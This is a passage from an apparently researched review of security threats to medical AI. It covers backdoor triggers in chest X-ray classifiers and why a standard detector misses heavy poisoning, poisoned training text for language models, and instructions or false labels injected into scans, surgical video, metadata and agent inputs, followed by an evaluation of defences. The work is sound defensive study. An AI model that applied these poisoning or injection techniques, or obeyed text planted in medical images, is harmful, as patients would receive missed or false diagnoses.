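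Ransomware also appears to kill patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals to Medicare claims. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38% among patients already admitted when an attack began. This is a relative increase, so if 3 in 100 such patients would normally have died, about 4 in 100 died during an attack. The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

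Attacks on hospitals also strain neighbouring ones. During a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two nearby emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, according to AHA (2023).

Motive explains the absence of reported scan tampering better than lack of access does. Most intruders want money, and locking or stealing files is a proven way to get it. A ransomware gang must be able to overwrite a hospital's files to encrypt them, so gangs that reached an image archive could presumably have altered scans instead.

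### Backdoors in image classifiers

A saboteur can also attack a model before any hospital uses it. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some of the training images and gives them a false label. The model learns to read ordinary images correctly but to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever it sees the trigger. Training on the mixture minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \sum_{x\in D_p} L\big(\theta, B(x), t\big)$$

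where $D_c$ is the set of clean images with their correct labels $y$, $D_p$ is the set the attacker has chosen to poison, $B$ adds the trigger and $t$ is the attacker's answer. The attacker does not need to touch the training software. A network with enough capacity can make both sums small, so a test on clean images gives no warning.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, poisoned a public set of 4,708 chest X-rays, each either normal or showing pneumonia. Tamang added a trigger, a white square of 3×3 pixels near one corner, to about 47 of the pneumonia X-rays (1% of the set) and relabelled them as normal. The model trained on this set classified 98.9% of new pneumonia X-rays as normal when they contained the trigger. Its accuracy on clean images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for an unpoisoned model.

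The table gives averages over five training runs and includes CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, for comparison. "Caught" is the share of poisoned training images that a standard detector found.

| Share poisoned | X-rays: trigger works | X-rays: clean accuracy | X-rays: caught | Photographs: trigger works | Photographs: caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.9% | 86.6% | – | 3.9% | – |
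| 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% | 99.6% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 86.2% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 100% | 75.6% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 0% |

The X-rays were only 28×28 pixels, so the square trigger covered more than 1% of each image, and anyone looking for it would have seen it. Hospital images are far larger, and the experiment doesn't show how small a trigger could be and still work on them.

The detector, activation clustering, divides the training images with a given label into two groups according to their features. It raises an alarm if the smaller group makes up no more than 35% of the total. If a share $q$ of the original data had the attacker's label and the attacker relabels a further share $p$, the poisoned part of that class is

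$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

Each of the ten classes of photographs makes up 10% of the set. If an attacker poisons 5% of the set, poisoned images make up 0.05/0.15, or 33%, of the target class, which is just under the detector's limit. At 10% poisoning they make up half the class and are no longer a suspicious minority. This is probably why the detector found nothing in that test, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. About a quarter of the X-rays were normal, so even at 10% poisoning, poisoned images made up only about 28% of their class. The detector's success on X-rays therefore depends partly on how common the attacker's chosen diagnosis is.

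The detector also needs the complete training set. A developer has that, but a hospital that buys the finished model normally doesn't.

### Tampered models and poisoned text

An attacker can also tamper with the public models that many developers start from. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, studied MedCLIP, a model that matches chest X-rays with written descriptions. Mismatching 0.05% of the image-text data was enough to create a backdoor that worked 99% of the time. However, their attacker downloads the model, retrains it with an algorithm designed for the attack and uploads the result for others to use. Someone who controls the whole training process doesn't need to keep the poisoned share small, so the figure doesn't mean that 0.05% of bad data in a hospital's archive would have the same effect. Jin and colleagues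 think that poisoning the original training of a large company's model may be difficult in practice.

An attacker can tamper with something much smaller than a whole model. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied learned prompts, which are short lists of numbers, not written instructions, that adapt a public model to a new task without changing the model. An attacker could offer to train a prompt for a clinic or post one online. When the team moved backdoored prompts between four medical models, the backdoors carried over, but how well they did so depended on the direction of transfer and the dataset.

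A clinic with a small set of trustworthy labelled images can reduce the danger by training a new prompt that does the same task but is kept different from the suspect one. In Khan and colleagues' tests, this weakened backdoors more consistently than blurring or compressing the images did.

To use a backdoor, a saboteur must poison the training data and later get the trigger onto the right patient's image. Adding the trigger requires much the same access as altering the scan directly. The main advantage is reliability, because the same trigger works on every image and the attacker doesn't need a surrogate model. Backdoors therefore suit people who submit their own images, such as the fraudsters in the previous section, better than they suit intruders.

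Poisoned training text can make a language model give harmful answers without any further action by the attacker. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre whose researchers ran the study, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. That would be one million words in a collection of 100 billion. The attacker wouldn't need access to the developer's computers, since false articles on the web could end up in the training data.

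Standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. The team built a program that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

Alber and colleagues studied language models, not image classifiers, so their 0.001% can't be compared directly with Tamang's 1%. They also measured a general rise in harmful answers, while Tamang measured how often a trigger controls a particular answer. Poisoned text could spread errors to many patients at once, but the attacker would have little control over who received them.

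### Overrated or undetected?

None of these studies or incident figures includes a confirmed case of someone altering a scan to cause a misdiagnosis. Huq and Alves list image manipulation only as a potential consequence of exposed servers, and the poisoning experiments were simulations.

One explanation is that researchers overrated the threat. Bortsova and colleagues cited a market forecast that 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems through 2022 would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. But attackers break into hospital systems hundreds of times a year, and once inside, they nearly always commit theft or extortion.

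The other explanation is that tampering happens but nobody finds it. Counts of ransomware and data breaches wouldn't include a secretly altered scan. In the blind CT-GAN trial, only one radiologist noticed anything odd about the forgeries. If a tumour is erased from a scan and found later, it looks like one the radiologist missed, and few hospitals use digital signatures that would reveal the change.

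How much the silence proves depends on the number of attacks. If hospitals discover each case independently with probability $d$, the chance that $N$ cases all stay hidden is

$$(1-d)^N$$

Suppose each attack has a probability $d$ of being discovered. If $d$ is 5%, a single attack would stay hidden 95% of the time and ten attacks would all stay hidden 60% of the time, but a hundred would all stay hidden only 0.6% of the time. Nobody knows the real value of $d$. If it is 1%, a hundred attacks would still have a 37% chance of all staying hidden. The absence of known attacks is therefore reasonable evidence against widespread tampering but very weak evidence against a few isolated cases.

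How much evidence an attack leaves also depends on what the attacker wants. Extortionists must tell the hospital what they have done, and terrorists usually want the public to know, so successful attacks of these kinds should have left more evidence than a secret murder. The threat looks overrated as a general danger to hospitals, but the record can't show whether it is overrated when a well-resourced attacker targets one person.

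Hospitals could cheaply get better evidence of whether scans have been altered by comparing a random sample of archived scans with copies or hashes made at capture and stored separately. If 3,000 scans all matched, the hospital could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 had changed. That would rule out large-scale tampering at that hospital, but the sample would almost certainly miss a single altered scan.

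## Instructions hidden in medical images

Pixel attacks, forged tumours and poisoned training data all take software and some technical skill. Vision-language models allow an easier attack because they process text as well as images. An attacker can add text to a scan, or to the file that contains it, telling the model what to report.

### Why words in an image can change a diagnosis

A vision-language model works on one long sequence. It contains the developer's instructions $s$, the user's question $u$ and the image $v$, encoded as the same kind of numbers that represent words. The model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and the probability of an answer with tokens $a_1$ to $a_T$ is

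$$P(a \mid s, u, v) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s, u, v, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Everything in a model's input, including the image, can affect every token it generates. Developers mark where their own instructions end and the user's question begins, and they train models to give some parts of the input priority. But training only changes the probabilities of different outputs, so text in the image can still have the same effect as a sentence from the user.

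In ordinary software, a programmer can make a database treat whatever someone types into a name field as data, so that it never runs as a command. But current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data", as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page may decide what the page contains, but has no right to redirect an assistant that reads it for someone else. A clinic that supplies a scan likewise has no right to redirect an assistant that reads the scan for someone else.

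A model that couldn't read text would be immune to instructions written in medical images, but it would also miss the images' left and right markers, dates and scale bars.

Researchers use "prompt injection" for two kinds of attack. One inserts an instruction, for example to leave a tumour out of the report. The other inserts false information, such as a wrong label or a fake reading from another device. The difference matters because a model trained to ignore every instruction from outsiders could still base its report on a false label.

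### Comparison with pixel attacks

| | Pixel attack | Injected text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Programming and optimisation | Writing a sentence and editing a file |
| Access to the model | Parameters, a surrogate or many queries | None, though repeated attempts can help |
| Transfer | Depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target | The same text has misled models from several companies, to varying degrees |
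| Visibility | Usually invisible | Readable in principle, but possibly faint, tiny or outside the picture |
| Possible outputs | One of a classifier's fixed diagnoses, or text from a vision-language model | Anything the model can write, and any action it has permission to take |

Pixel changes can also control the free text a model writes. *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* (2025) describes PGD attacks that make a medical model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. PGD needs the model's gradient. MedFocusLeak doesn't, but it needs several other AI models, whereas injecting text into an image takes only an image editor.

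Anyone who finds injected text can read it, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. A hidden instruction to overlook a tumour is clearly deliberate, whereas investigators might struggle to prove that faint noise in a file was added on purpose.

### Eighteen cancer images

Clusmann and colleagues tested injected instructions on 18 images, three of each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopic images of digestive tract cancers, and stained tissue. Every image showed a cancer confirmed by tissue examination. The team asked each model to describe the image and counted how often it reported no lesion. They put the instruction in the text of the request, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it.

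The table's last column is calculated from the two before it. It gives the share of normally detected lesions that the attack hid, assuming the attack never helped a model find a lesion.

| Model | Organ identified | Lesion miss rate, no attack | Lesion miss rate, attack | Detectable lesions hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 17% | 57% | 48% |
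| GPT-4o | 79% | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 74% | 41% | 92% | 86% |

Clusmann and colleagues measured the attack's success by the rise in the miss rate, which was 67 percentage points for GPT-4o and 51 for Reka Core. Among the lesions each model could find without the attack, it worked equally well on both. Reka Core's rise was smaller because it already missed 41% of lesions without the attack, so there were fewer additional lesions it could miss.

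The team counted 594 attacks, but these were repeated questions about the same 18 images. GPT-4o's miss rate of 22% without an attack is four images out of 18. If we treat each image as one independent case, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 45%. The effect of the attack is too large and too consistent across models to be chance. The differences between image types mean little, because the average success rates of 32% on ultrasound and 61% on tissue each come from three images.

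The models also did poorly even without an attack. The best one failed to name the organ in a fifth of its answers. Because every image showed cancer, a model that reported a lesion in every image would have had a perfect score without an attack. The experiment therefore can't show how well the models distinguished cancer from healthy tissue, or whether injected text could make them report a cancer that wasn't there.

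Faint or tiny lettering worked about as well as large, clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core. With faint lettering, Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of lesions, fewer than with no attack. Presumably it couldn't read the text, and the improvement was due to chance. An attacker who makes text hard for people to see therefore risks making it unreadable to the model too. Instructions in the preceding image were less effective, and the simple defences the team tried failed for three of the four models.

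### Surgical video

Zhang and colleagues extended the attacks to video in February 2026, using 100 clips from public recordings of keyhole operations and colonoscopies. Most clips were about 30 seconds long. Three of the eight tasks each involved spotting one type of object still inside the patient (a sponge, a needle or a specimen bag). The other five were to detect bleeding, detect polyps, name the stage of the operation, grade the surgeon's skill, and judge whether the surgeon had exposed the right structures before cutting in a gallbladder operation. The table shows average accuracy.

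| Attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-o4-mini-high | Qwen 2.5-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 74% | 65% | 70% |
| False statement in the question | 45% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| Overlay in the first frame only | 71% | 61% | 44% | 39% |
| Overlay in the last frame only | 73% | 57% | 39% | 59% |
| Overlay in the first half | 54% | 29% | 30% | 26% |
| Overlay throughout | 50% | 22% | 24% | 16% |

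Zhang and colleagues' attacks used false information rather than instructions. In the text attack, the question itself contained a false statement about the video. A model can't tell whether an intruder or the surgeon wrote that statement, so this test partly measures how readily a model accepts what its user says. The overlay is a better test of outside interference because it imitated the status display of another detection system, which the model could have checked against the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes warned that the overlay didn't match the video.

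Altering a single frame lowered accuracy in every model. Vision-language models often process only a sample of a video's frames, so the altered frame may have been a much larger share of the model's input than of the full video. A 30-second clip at 25 frames per second, for example, has 750 frames.

Five of the eight tasks had the same flaw as the cancer images because every clip contained the sponge, needle, bag, bleeding or polyp in question. A closer study of bleeding corrected this by adding ten clips without bleeding to the ten with it. The overlay always displayed the wrong answer. In a third version, the team disguised the overlay as readings from surgical equipment.

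| Model | Bleeding, no attack | Bleeding, overlay | Bleeding, disguised overlay | No bleeding, no attack | No bleeding, overlay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 93% | 90% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 90% | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 58% | 70% | 3% |

Injected text can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed bleeding. Two of the perfect scores also overstated the models' accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen found all the bleeding, but even without an attack they reported bleeding in more than a quarter of the clips that had none.

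Because the disguised overlay still misled two models, Zhang and colleagues concluded that a surgical team watching the screen is not a sufficient safeguard. But they didn't test whether surgeons would notice the overlay. A surgeon looking at a bleeding vessel is also unlikely to believe a model that reports no bleeding. A forgotten sponge is a more worrying case, because the surgeon would be relying on the model to find something that people had overlooked.

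The team also asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before giving a verdict. Without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro got all four right every time. With the overlay, it got each one right in 73% to 90% of cases, and its verdict was right in 77%. GPT-o4-mini-high judged the flow correctly in 37% of cases. Its verdict was also right in 37%, compared with 50% when it answered directly.

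The experiment doesn't establish whether the overlay corrupts how a model perceives the scene, as Zhang and colleagues inferred from this, or merely overrides its conclusion. The written observations are part of the model's answer, so the overlay can affect them too. An overlay that leads a model to deny the bleeding might also lead it to write matching observations, even if its encoder represented the blood correctly. Either way, a doctor can't rely on the model's description to expose a false verdict, because the description may also be wrong.

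### False labels and newer models

The models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on close-up photographs of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles. They added one word naming the wrong diagnosis in a corner of the picture, in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored alongside the pixels), or both. Accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 2% in every test.

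The false word hardly changed the models' stated confidence. When the team repeated the question, a model contradicted itself on 15% to 25% of the images without the false word, but gave the same wrong answer almost every time with it. A user who asked again to check would therefore have been falsely reassured. The rest of each answer, such as the estimated age and body part, was about as accurate as before.

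An accuracy of 0% shows that the models copied the word, since random guessing would have been right about half the time. Güler and colleagues call their design a worst case because the attacker has to know the correct diagnosis to write the opposite. But many attackers wouldn't need to know it. A saboteur who wanted melanomas missed could put the same reassuring word on every image, and a dishonest dermatologist could label every mole as cancer.

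The models were also weak without an attack. Guessing would have scored 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. A model that can barely read an image can reasonably give weight to a label. But labels can also mislead a model that does well without them. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues showed older models slides of thyroid cancer and asked which mutation the tumour had. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 93% of the time on unmarked slides and 0% of the time when someone had written the wrong mutation on the slide.

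That study looked at markings that mislead models by accident. Pathologists often write on glass slides. In five German institutes, 18% of slides had pen marks, and two thirds of those, or about 12% of all slides, had readable text. Most such notes are presumably correct, so they would make a model look better in tests than it is, and the few wrong ones would mislead it. Even a logo could mislead the models. When the team put the emblem of a made-up prostate cancer centre on slides of ovarian cancer, or the reverse, the models named the right organ in no more than 9% of cases.

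Late in 2026, Avelar's *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* tested false metadata on newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models had to check whether two CT series of the same chest covered the same region with no slices missing. Avelar removed or shifted slices in one series, then gave the models a false summary of the DICOM header (the part of the file that describes the scan) stating that the pair was complete. The table shows how often models that had spotted the fault from the images alone accepted the pair when given the false summary.

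| Model | Sound pairs rejected, image only | Faults accepted: summary with image | Faults accepted: summary after first answer | Faults accepted: summary from a tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55% | 2% | 91% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33% | 0% | 21% | 71% |
| Nemotron-3.5-VL | 17% | 43% | 100% | 61% |

Only the order or source of the evidence changed. A neutral request to confirm the answer reversed none of 1,072 correct rejections, so the models weren't just giving in to pressure. Avelar also reversed the order for the two Claude models, giving them the false summary first, and they corrected at least 98% of the errors once they saw the image.

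Haiku rejected more than half of the sound pairs, so some of its correct rejections were probably luck. The pattern was the same when Avelar counted only faults in pairs whose sound version the model had accepted. The experiment simulated faulty metadata, not an attack, but a falsified header would look the same to the model.

Newer models seem much better at resisting injected instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browsing assistant, injected instructions succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with the medical ones, because a model can learn to ignore a web page's hidden instruction that is foreign to the user's task, while a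 diagnosis written on a scan looks like part of the case.

### Agents that act on medical records

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and uses other programs, such as a search of the patient's record. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the possible harm grows with the agent's permissions. If a model only writes reports, injected text can make it write a wrong one. If the model can also change medication lists or order referrals, the same text might make it do those things.

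Extra steps can also make an agent easier to mislead. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that finds the lesion in a skin photograph, retrieves similar images with known diagnoses and then decides whether the lesion is cancer. When they added a false diagnosis to each photograph, the agent's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cancers and on other lesions) fell from 77% to 25%. The balanced accuracy of a model answering in one step fell from 74% to 38%.

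The retrieval program caused part of the extra damage. It compares images with an encoder that responds to lettering, so a photograph with a false diagnosis written on it retrieved images with that diagnosis, which the model then treated as supporting evidence. The effect depended on how the agent prepared the photograph for the search, which no ordinary accuracy test would reveal. The search result and the final answer were both wrong in 55% of cases when the agent cropped the photograph to the lesion, which kept the lettering large enough for the encoder to read, and in 35% when it shrank the whole photograph, which made the lettering too small.

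Paul and colleagues used two small open models, so a stronger agent might do better. But having several models discuss a case doesn't reliably help. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added one misleading passage to text-only patient cases. With Llama-3.3-70B, the passage changed 52% of a single model's correct answers to the attacker's chosen answer, and 61% of the correct answers from a system that can assign a team of agents. With the newer Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 29% and 27%. Discussion corrects errors when participants make different ones, but here every agent had read the same false passage.

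Most of the passages contained no instructions. In one example, a note citing an expert consensus changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive treatment to reassurance.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 completed clinical tasks far better than GPT-5.2 but was hardly more secure, so better models aren't automatically safer. *MPIB* (2026), a set of tests for medical prompt injection, points out that the usual attack success rates mix trivial compliance with serious clinical harm, so they need careful reading. For example, a model that follows an injected request to change its formatting fails the security test without harming a patient.

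### Where the text could enter

Hospitals receive many images from outside. Clusmann and colleagues give the example of a radiology practice that sends a scan on an unprotected disc or through a server. The image may already carry text that people have learned to ignore. *MedQA-MM* (2026) examines how such text gives away the answers in medical tests, and lists scanner overlays, watermarks, captions and file names among the sources.

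Metadata has more room for instructions than the picture does, and it is less visible. According to Yaben and colleagues, DICOM files can contain detailed clinical notes, which a doctor looking at the picture may never open. A digital signature on the file might not cover those notes. However, metadata can affect a model only if the software passes it on. Güler and colleagues got nearly the same result from metadata as from visible words, but they didn't establish which fields the three chatbot websites had processed, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

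An intruder can also plant instructions without altering the scan, because a model that helps interpret it may receive earlier reports, such as notes imported from other hospitals or documents retrieved from a medical database. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that ordinary tampering with a database can become prompt injection when software later copies the altered entry into a model's input.

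Finally, someone could add text to a request on its way to the company that runs the model. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that a malicious browser extension could do this on a doctor's computer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could happen between the surgical camera and the model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated this interference in 216 text conversations between patients and chatbots. The injected text led the chatbots to recommend unsafe treatment in 94% of trials.

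### Attacks on the user and attacks by the user

In all of these cases the user is the victim, because a doctor or patient asks an honest question about material that somebody else has altered. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user types the manipulative text, for instance to make a hospital's chatbot reveal other patients' records. Goh and colleagues also distinguish jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's refusals, for example by presenting a dangerous request as fiction.

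An attack is direct if the model's user makes it and indirect if someone else does, whatever the method. The PGD attacks in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* were direct, because the user changed an image's pixels to get an answer to a harmful question. A dentist who hid an instruction in an X-ray for an insurer's model would be making an indirect attack, because the insurer is the user. In DTap's medical tests, direct attacks generally succeeded more often than indirect ones, so a low success rate for one kind is weak evidence about the other.

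### Possible attackers and recorded cases

Clusmann and colleagues name cybercriminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors as possible attackers. Most of the objections to scan tampering also apply to injected text. But injecting text takes no technical skill, which would matter most to people who already control the file, such as a dishonest dentist. The dentist's attack would work only if the insurer's software used a model that reads text, and the companies that sell this software don't say whether it does.

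AI agents that can search records and send messages could give criminals a better reason to hide instructions in medical images. The instructions might get an agent to hand over patient data, and data thieves would not need it to make a false diagnosis.

None of these studies records a case in which injected text harmed a patient. Zhang and colleagues write that there is little evidence on how common such attacks are. In their pen-mark study of December 2024, Clusmann and colleagues called deliberate attacks hypothetical because no vision-language model was then licensed as a medical device. The FDA still seemed to have authorised none by June 2026, so there have been few authorised models to attack. Patients who get a wrong answer from a general chatbot also have no obvious place to report it.

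Accidental injection is the more likely problem for now, because it needs no attacker and the text is already on the slides. It would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because a model that copies a wrong label makes the same mistake as a model that misreads the tissue. To tell the two apart, a hospital would have to keep the exact image, metadata and text that the model received.

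## Defences for models that follow instructions

The easiest way to protect a vision-language model is to add a sentence to its instructions. Clusmann and colleagues tried this in September 2024 by repeating their attacks on the 18 cancer images with an added reminder to follow the highest ethical standards. They also tried a supervisor, a second copy of the model that received the first copy's answer, searched the image for malicious content, and then either repeated the answer or wrote its own. A third test combined the two defences.

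None of the defences helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut successful attacks from 35 out of 54 (64.8%) to 15 (27.8%). This model missed 17% of lesions without an attack, so some of the remaining 15 misses were probably ordinary errors.

Clusmann and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training explains the difference, but developers don't publish enough about how they train their models for anyone to check. Every image in the experiment contained a cancer, so a reminder that merely made the model report lesions more readily would have looked like a successful defence. Testing the reminder on healthy images would show whether it causes false alarms.

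### The limits of a second opinion

A supervisor looks at the same image as the first model, so the same text can mislead both. Paul and colleagues calculated how much this weakens any check that compares two answers. Their skin-lesion agent produces one diagnosis from its image search and another from its language model, and the check raises an alarm if they differ. When the only options are cancer and not cancer, two wrong answers are always the same, so the check misses every case in which both are wrong. The share of faulty cases it can catch is

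$$R = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of all cases with one wrong answer and $p_2$ the share with two. Under attack, $R$ was 57% when the agent searched with the whole photograph and 29% when it cropped the photograph to the lesion first.

The team then added a check for unusual image features. If either check flagged a problem, the agent made a new diagnosis without the image search, and gave no answer if that diagnosis was unstable. In the whole-photograph version, this cut stable wrong answers (those the model repeated in at least four of five runs) from 38% to 16%, and the agent left 18% of cases unanswered. In the cropped version, stable wrong answers fell only from 44% to 40%, and the agent left 12% of cases unanswered.

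### Worked examples

Developers can also steer a model by placing sample questions and answers before the user's question. In *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, from June 2025, some examples pair a harmful question, such as how to exaggerate an illness for money, with a refusal, and others pair an ordinary clinical question with a helpful answer. Language models wrote the examples, so the method needs no time from doctors.

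The team tested two versions of LLaVA-Med, an open medical model, on 660 images with harmful and legitimate questions about each. These are the results with refusal examples only:

| Model | Refusal examples | Harmful requests answered | Legitimate questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Med v1 | 0 | 72.6% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-Med v1 | 2 | 17.9% | 30.6% |
| LLaVA-Med v1 | 16 | 32.6% | 6.3% |
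| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 0 | 61.5% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 2 | 44.8% | 4.4% |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 16 | 47.3% | 4.7% |

With two examples, the older model became much safer but refused nearly a third of legitimate questions. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, then for each harmful answer prevented, the older model would refuse about 520 more legitimate questions with two examples and about 105 more with 16. Mixing in helpful examples reduces unnecessary refusals but lets more harmful requests through. Putting the refusal examples last made the model refuse more questions, both harmful and legitimate.

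The figures are approximate because the team counted any answer containing a word such as "sorry" or "illegal" as a refusal. An evasive answer without such words would count as compliance.

This defence also addresses harmful requests from the user, not text hidden in an image. When a doctor asks an honest question about a scan with a false note on it, the model needs to ignore the note and read the scan. These examples don't teach it to do that.

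### Separating instructions from data

*OCR-Mediated Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes attacks through images to systems that don't treat text inside an image as untrusted input. A developer can put markers around untrusted material, or train a model to ignore any commands inside it.

Sakib and colleagues compared several such defences on 591 text-only medical exam questions. They extended each patient case with a passage arguing for a wrong answer. Two of the passage's eight versions contained commands to the model, and the other six used persuasion, such as citing an invented study. The table shows how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's choice, and the accuracy without an attack.

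| Defence | Qwen, attack success | Llama, attack success | Llama, clean accuracy | Llama agents, attack success | Llama agents, clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.7% | 52.2% | 83.2% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the instructions | 20.1% | 51.0% | 83.6% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Markers around the case | 30.3% | 53.6% | 83.2% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 18.3% | 27.5% | 83.2% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
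| PromptArmor (finds and deletes injected text) | 14.3% | 17.7% | 83.9% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign (model trained to separate) | – | 48.9% | 76.5% | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Check against the patient's findings | 4.1% | 5.6% | 82.9% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

Markers alone didn't help. Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injected commands, reduced attacks only slightly and made the agents much less accurate. PromptGuard 2 didn't lower clean accuracy, but the system didn't answer flagged cases, so an attacker could still deprive a doctor of the model's help.

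These defences did badly because most of the passages contained no command. For each of the two passages that did contain one, at least one existing defence stopped the attack on the agents. Against a note claiming that a team of experts agreed on the wrong answer, the best existing defence let through 31% of attacks with Qwen and 44% with Llama. PromptArmor flagged nothing in two further sets of cases where the false text used persuasion rather than a command.

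The same problem arises with the false labels on skin photographs and the fake status displays on surgical videos, which contain no commands either.

### Checking claims against findings

The last row of the table shows Sakib and colleagues' own defence. They had noticed that in 84–89% of the cases where a model followed a false passage, it rejected the passage when asked separately whether the patient's findings supported it.

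The defence starts after the system answers. A small model sorts the sentences of the case into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A larger model looks for any judgement that supports the answer. If it finds one, it checks every judgement against the findings alone. The software deletes those that fail, and the system answers again. This costs about $2 per 1,000 cases.

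The defence also deletes some correct advice. A true expert note raised the Qwen agents' accuracy from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence. On the hardest questions, true notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence. The checker keeps only the notes it can confirm, so it tends to delete advice on questions the model can't answer itself, where a doctor's note is most useful.

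The defence assumes that the findings are genuine, so a forged lab value would get through. An attacker could also write a false finding on a scan, such as a measurement or device reading. To catch this, the model would have to check the text against the image, and some models read medical images too poorly to do that.

### Removing text from images

Software can remove text from an image before the model sees it, so that nobody has to decide whether the text is true. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) proposes a selective version for wearable cameras. A text reader finds each piece of text, a language model scores how likely it is to act as a malicious instruction, and the software blurs anything above a threshold. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, train models to locate private text, such as patients' details on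 medical images, so that software can mask it. A hospital could use the same technique against injected text.

Scans also carry text that the model needs. Without a scale bar or a recorded measurement, it may be unable to determine a tumour's size, and without a side marker it could report a fracture in the wrong hand. Selectively blurring text that scores as a malicious instruction doesn't fully solve this, because the score is little help in judging whether "14 mm" is true. A hospital could mask all the lettering and supply the side and scale from the image file instead, but it would then need signatures or hashes to protect the file.

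*QuISE* (2026) changes the meaning of text in an image instead of deleting it, because deletion can damage the surrounding picture. In its tests on general images, this restored accuracy almost to the level on clean images, while changing the lettering's appearance helped little. On a scan, though, changing a genuine side marker or measurement would introduce the kind of error the defence is supposed to prevent.

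Text detection works better as a defence when the images normally contain no text. In Paul and colleagues' experiment, a standard text detector caught 83% of attacked skin photographs and flagged 5% of clean ones. The same detector would flag nearly every X-ray, because most carry a side marker.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, leave the image alone and make the encoder less able to read. They worked with CLIP encoders, which summarise an image as one list of numbers. Components called attention heads determine how much each part of the image contributes to that summary. The team scored each head $h$ by how much of its attention went to lettering in a set of test images:

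$$T_h = \sum_x \frac{\text{attention of } h \text{ to lettering in } x}{\text{attention of } h \text{ to all of } x}$$

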